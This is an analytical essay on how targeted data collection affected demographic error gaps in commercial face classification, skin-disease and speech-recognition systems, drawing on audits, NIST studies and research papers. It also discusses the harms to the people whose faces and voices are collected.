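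The test set has about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's errors on them fell from about 56 to 4, a drop too large to be explained by chance. No vendor got worse on lighter-skinned men, and overall error fell too, so levelling down can't explain the change either.

The result also shows that the 2017 error rates were far above the lowest achievable rate. If poor lighting or ambiguous faces had made a fifth of these women impossible to classify, Microsoft could not have reached a 1.5% error rate on the same portraits.

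Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had run this test on their services in 2017. Their high error rates in August 2018 show that the industry as a whole had not solved the problem, which counts against the idea that every vendor's software was improving anyway. But the two companies may have improved as much as IBM from a worse start.

### What the companies said they changed

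The auditors sent their findings to the three vendors in December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months.

Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training and test datasets, started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. It reported that error rates for people with darker skin had fallen by a factor of up to 20. On the auditors' portraits, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by a factor of about 14.

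In MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said IBM's new version used half a million balanced images and a different neural network. He also said that IBM had been working on it for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the audit. By that timeline, the work would have started in mid-2017, months before IBM received the findings.

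Face++ had the largest drop in error rate in percentage points, but the reason is unclear. Buolamwini and Raji found little public response from the company, though they searched only English-language sources.

Kairos, whose founder responded publicly to the first audit, also stressed the importance of diverse training data. Amazon rejected the re-audit. According to VentureBeat, it said an updated version of its service showed no difference in gender classification accuracy between ethnic groups. It also objected that the auditors had not stated their confidence threshold, and that classifying a face's gender is a different task from identifying the person. The last point is correct and limits what the audit shows about face recognition, but it does not cast doubt on the gender results.

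### Why the audits can't isolate the data

IBM and Microsoft each say they introduced new data and a new or improved model at the same time, so the audits measure the combined effect. Microsoft's improved classifier might also have included some form of reweighting, in which case the gain would reflect both reweighting and new data.

Changing the confidence threshold can change a system's reported error rate without any new data or training. IBM ran its own version of the audit, counting only predictions made with more than 99% confidence, and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Raji had measured 17.0%. Suppose a classifier gets 17 of 100 women wrong but is more than 99% confident about only 60 of them, including 2 of its mistakes. Counting only those 60 gives an error rate of 3.3%, but the other 40 women get no answer. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence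 scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a strict threshold would have excluded darker-skinned women more often.

The companies also knew which task and which groups the auditors had tested. They didn't have the portraits, but the published description was detailed enough for them to build a similar test set and tune their services on it. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested several tasks on photographs of 80 celebrities to look for signs of such narrow improvement. It included Clarifai, a vendor that no earlier audit had covered. The table shows the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups in October 2019.

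| Vendor | Earlier public audit of gender classification | Gap, gender | Gap, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.3 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft had said that its new data collection focused on age as well as skin tone and gender, yet more than a year later its age estimates were still far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may only push companies to fix the tasks that auditors publicise. There are no earlier age results for comparison, so the gap may once have been wider. Each group had only 20 celebrities, so a few whose ages are hard to guess could shift the result by several points. Even so, the results suggest that whatever fixed gender classification did not fully fix age estimation, a closely related task.

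The controlled experiments by Hong and colleagues make it plausible that the new faces helped, but they can't show how much of IBM's or Microsoft's improvement came from those faces.

### Official tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, which might lock someone out of a phone. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, which might lead police to the wrong suspect.

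In its 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that most performed differently across demographic groups. In comparisons of two photographs, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest false positive rates.

Some algorithms developed in Asia did not show the large difference between Asian and white faces. Their developers probably trained them on more Asian faces, which fits the view that training data matter. But the developers also differ in other ways, and NIST did not test what caused this result.

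NIST has continued to publish results for newer algorithms in *FRTE Demographics*, which summarises how both error rates vary with age, sex and race in a table last updated on March 5, 2025. It rates each algorithm separately, so buyers can compare products, but it gives no overall figure for bias in face recognition today. It also notes that false negatives depend strongly on image quality. A developer who sees many false negatives in one group may therefore need better lighting or cameras more than new training data.

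NIST's tests are harder for a company to dismiss than an outside audit, because developers submit their algorithms voluntarily and NIST runs all of them under the same conditions. But the tests cannot separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new model, because NIST evaluates finished algorithms and does not control how developers train them.

### Skin disease and speech

*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou et al., 2022) introduced the Diverse Dermatology Images set, 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. About a third show the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. In distinguishing malignant from benign conditions, three existing classifiers had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.72 on the two lightest skin types and 0.50 to 0.57, little better than guessing, on the two darkest.

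Fine-tuning on part of the new set closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This is better evidence that new data helps than the face audits are, because the researchers compared the same models before and after fine-tuning and could attribute the change to it. However, the test images came from the same clinics as the new training images, so some of the improvement may reflect those clinics' cameras and mix of diseases. The estimates are also imprecise, because only about 200 photographs of the darkest skin types had to be split between training and testing.

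The biopsies may have mattered as much as the choice of patients, because dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin. Labelling new images by eye could therefore add labelling errors. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, errors of this kind often left a wider gap than removing the group did.

Doctors may still diagnose some skin tones less accurately when they use a model that performs equally well on all of them, so better training data alone may not remove the disparity. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh and colleagues (2024) gave doctors suggestions from a model designed to perform equally well across skin tones. The suggestions made both dermatologists and general practitioners more accurate, but widened the general practitioners' accuracy gap between light and dark skin.

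The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing or added words per 100 spoken. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews and found an average rate of 35 for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification*, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make a Google speech recogniser more accurate for speakers of African American English. They trained a classifier to detect African American English and combined its output with approximate location data to select recordings from a large pool of voice queries. The queries had no human transcripts, so they used machine-generated ones for training. Fine-tuning on the selected recordings reduced the gap in word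 error rate between African American English and mainstream American English by 38.5%, which would shrink a gap of 10 percentage points to about 6.

The recogniser got no worse on mainstream American English, so the gap must have narrowed because it made fewer errors on African American English. The method is closer to active learning than to recruiting new speakers, because it chooses from recordings that Google already had. Reusing these recordings is cheap for Google, but the speakers didn't record their queries for this purpose.

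### The people who supply the data

Collecting face data for a product can harm the people being scanned. In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported on contractors gathering face scans for Google, which wanted its Pixel 4 phone to recognise people with darker skin. Several workers said managers had told them to target darker-skinned people, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to offer $5 gift cards. Some said they had been told to hurry people through the consent form, describe the scan as a game, or hide that the phone was recording.

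Google said it wanted the phone's face unlock feature to work fairly and securely for a wide range of people. It suspended the collection and began an investigation, saying that the alleged deception would violate its rules for research with volunteers. The workers' accounts are allegations, but if they are accurate, people were treated badly in a collection whose stated purpose was close to what the earlier audits had recommended.

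Raji and colleagues describe two other cases. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs that Flickr users had posted under open licences, but neither the photographers nor the people pictured had agreed to let the images be used in face recognition research. A startup made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to the faces of millions of citizens, including through security cameras and a national database. Both projects increased the variety of faces available for training, but people could not easily refuse to take part.

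Such cases support the argument that the communities a developer wants to sample should control the collection. They bear the risk of leaks and surveillance, so they should decide whether the product is worth building, who may use the data and when to delete it. Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, offers one model. With Google's support, it gathered about 600 hours of African American English speech from volunteers, and it owns the recordings and controls their licensing. A university can't speak for everyone who uses a dialect, but unlike a person who has sold a face scan for $5, it can refuse uses that the speakers would object to.

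Leaving a group out of the data harms its members too. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, uses the term "exclusion overhead" for the extra time and effort that people spend on systems designed for someone else. Her example is Uber's identity check, which requires drivers to stop and photograph themselves. Errors in this check have cost drivers income. One transgender driver reported more than 100 checks in 18 months and a suspension because the photographs seemed inconsistent. A Black driver sued Uber after it deactivated his account, alleging that the software did not recognise his face.

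This reply is strong against a policy of not collecting data, but weaker against community control, because a group could agree to supply data on its own terms. It also holds only if the company keeps using the system. Uber could check drivers' identities another way, which would avoid both the errors and the data collection.

Greater accuracy doesn't settle whether a use is acceptable either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false face matches, as of March 2026. One woman was arrested while eight months pregnant, although the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. More training data might have prevented her arrest, but so might an officer comparing her with the footage. People who expect police to use a system against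 them may reasonably decline to help improve it.

### What a company would have to publish

Unlike most laboratory experiments, before-and-after audits measure the service that customers can buy. They also capture the effects of any labelling mistakes and odd sources in the new data that companies had to find for themselves. The face audits therefore show that a company can greatly reduce errors on a neglected group within months without making the service worse for others. They can't show whether another company would get the same result by collecting similar data.

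IBM's case shows what is missing. The table gives the error rate for darker-skinned women for each combination of data and network.

| Training data | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 34.7% | Not published |
| New balanced data | Not published | 17.0% |

If the new network trained on the old data had an error rate of 33%, most of the improvement would depend on the new images. If it had an error rate of 18%, IBM could have achieved nearly all of the improvement without them. Testing both missing combinations of network and training data would also show whether the new images help one network more than the other.

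Even a complete table would not show that choosing balanced images mattered, because the new dataset may also have been larger. To test this, IBM would also need to train a version on an equally large dataset with the old proportions, and repeat the comparison with group DRO or reweighting.

A company would need to report how many training examples it had from each group before and after targeted collection, and where the new ones came from. It would also need to test every version on the same images, none of them used for tuning. For each group, it would need to publish the number of people tested, the errors at a fixed threshold and the share of people for whom the system gave no answer. Results on related tasks, such as age estimation, would show whether the improvement was limited to the original task. A record of how the company recruited and paid people, and what they agreed to, would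 let outsiders judge the burden on those sampled.

Training the extra models would probably cost much less than collecting half a million photographs. The company could publish all these figures without releasing any of the photographs, so privacy is not a good reason to withhold them.
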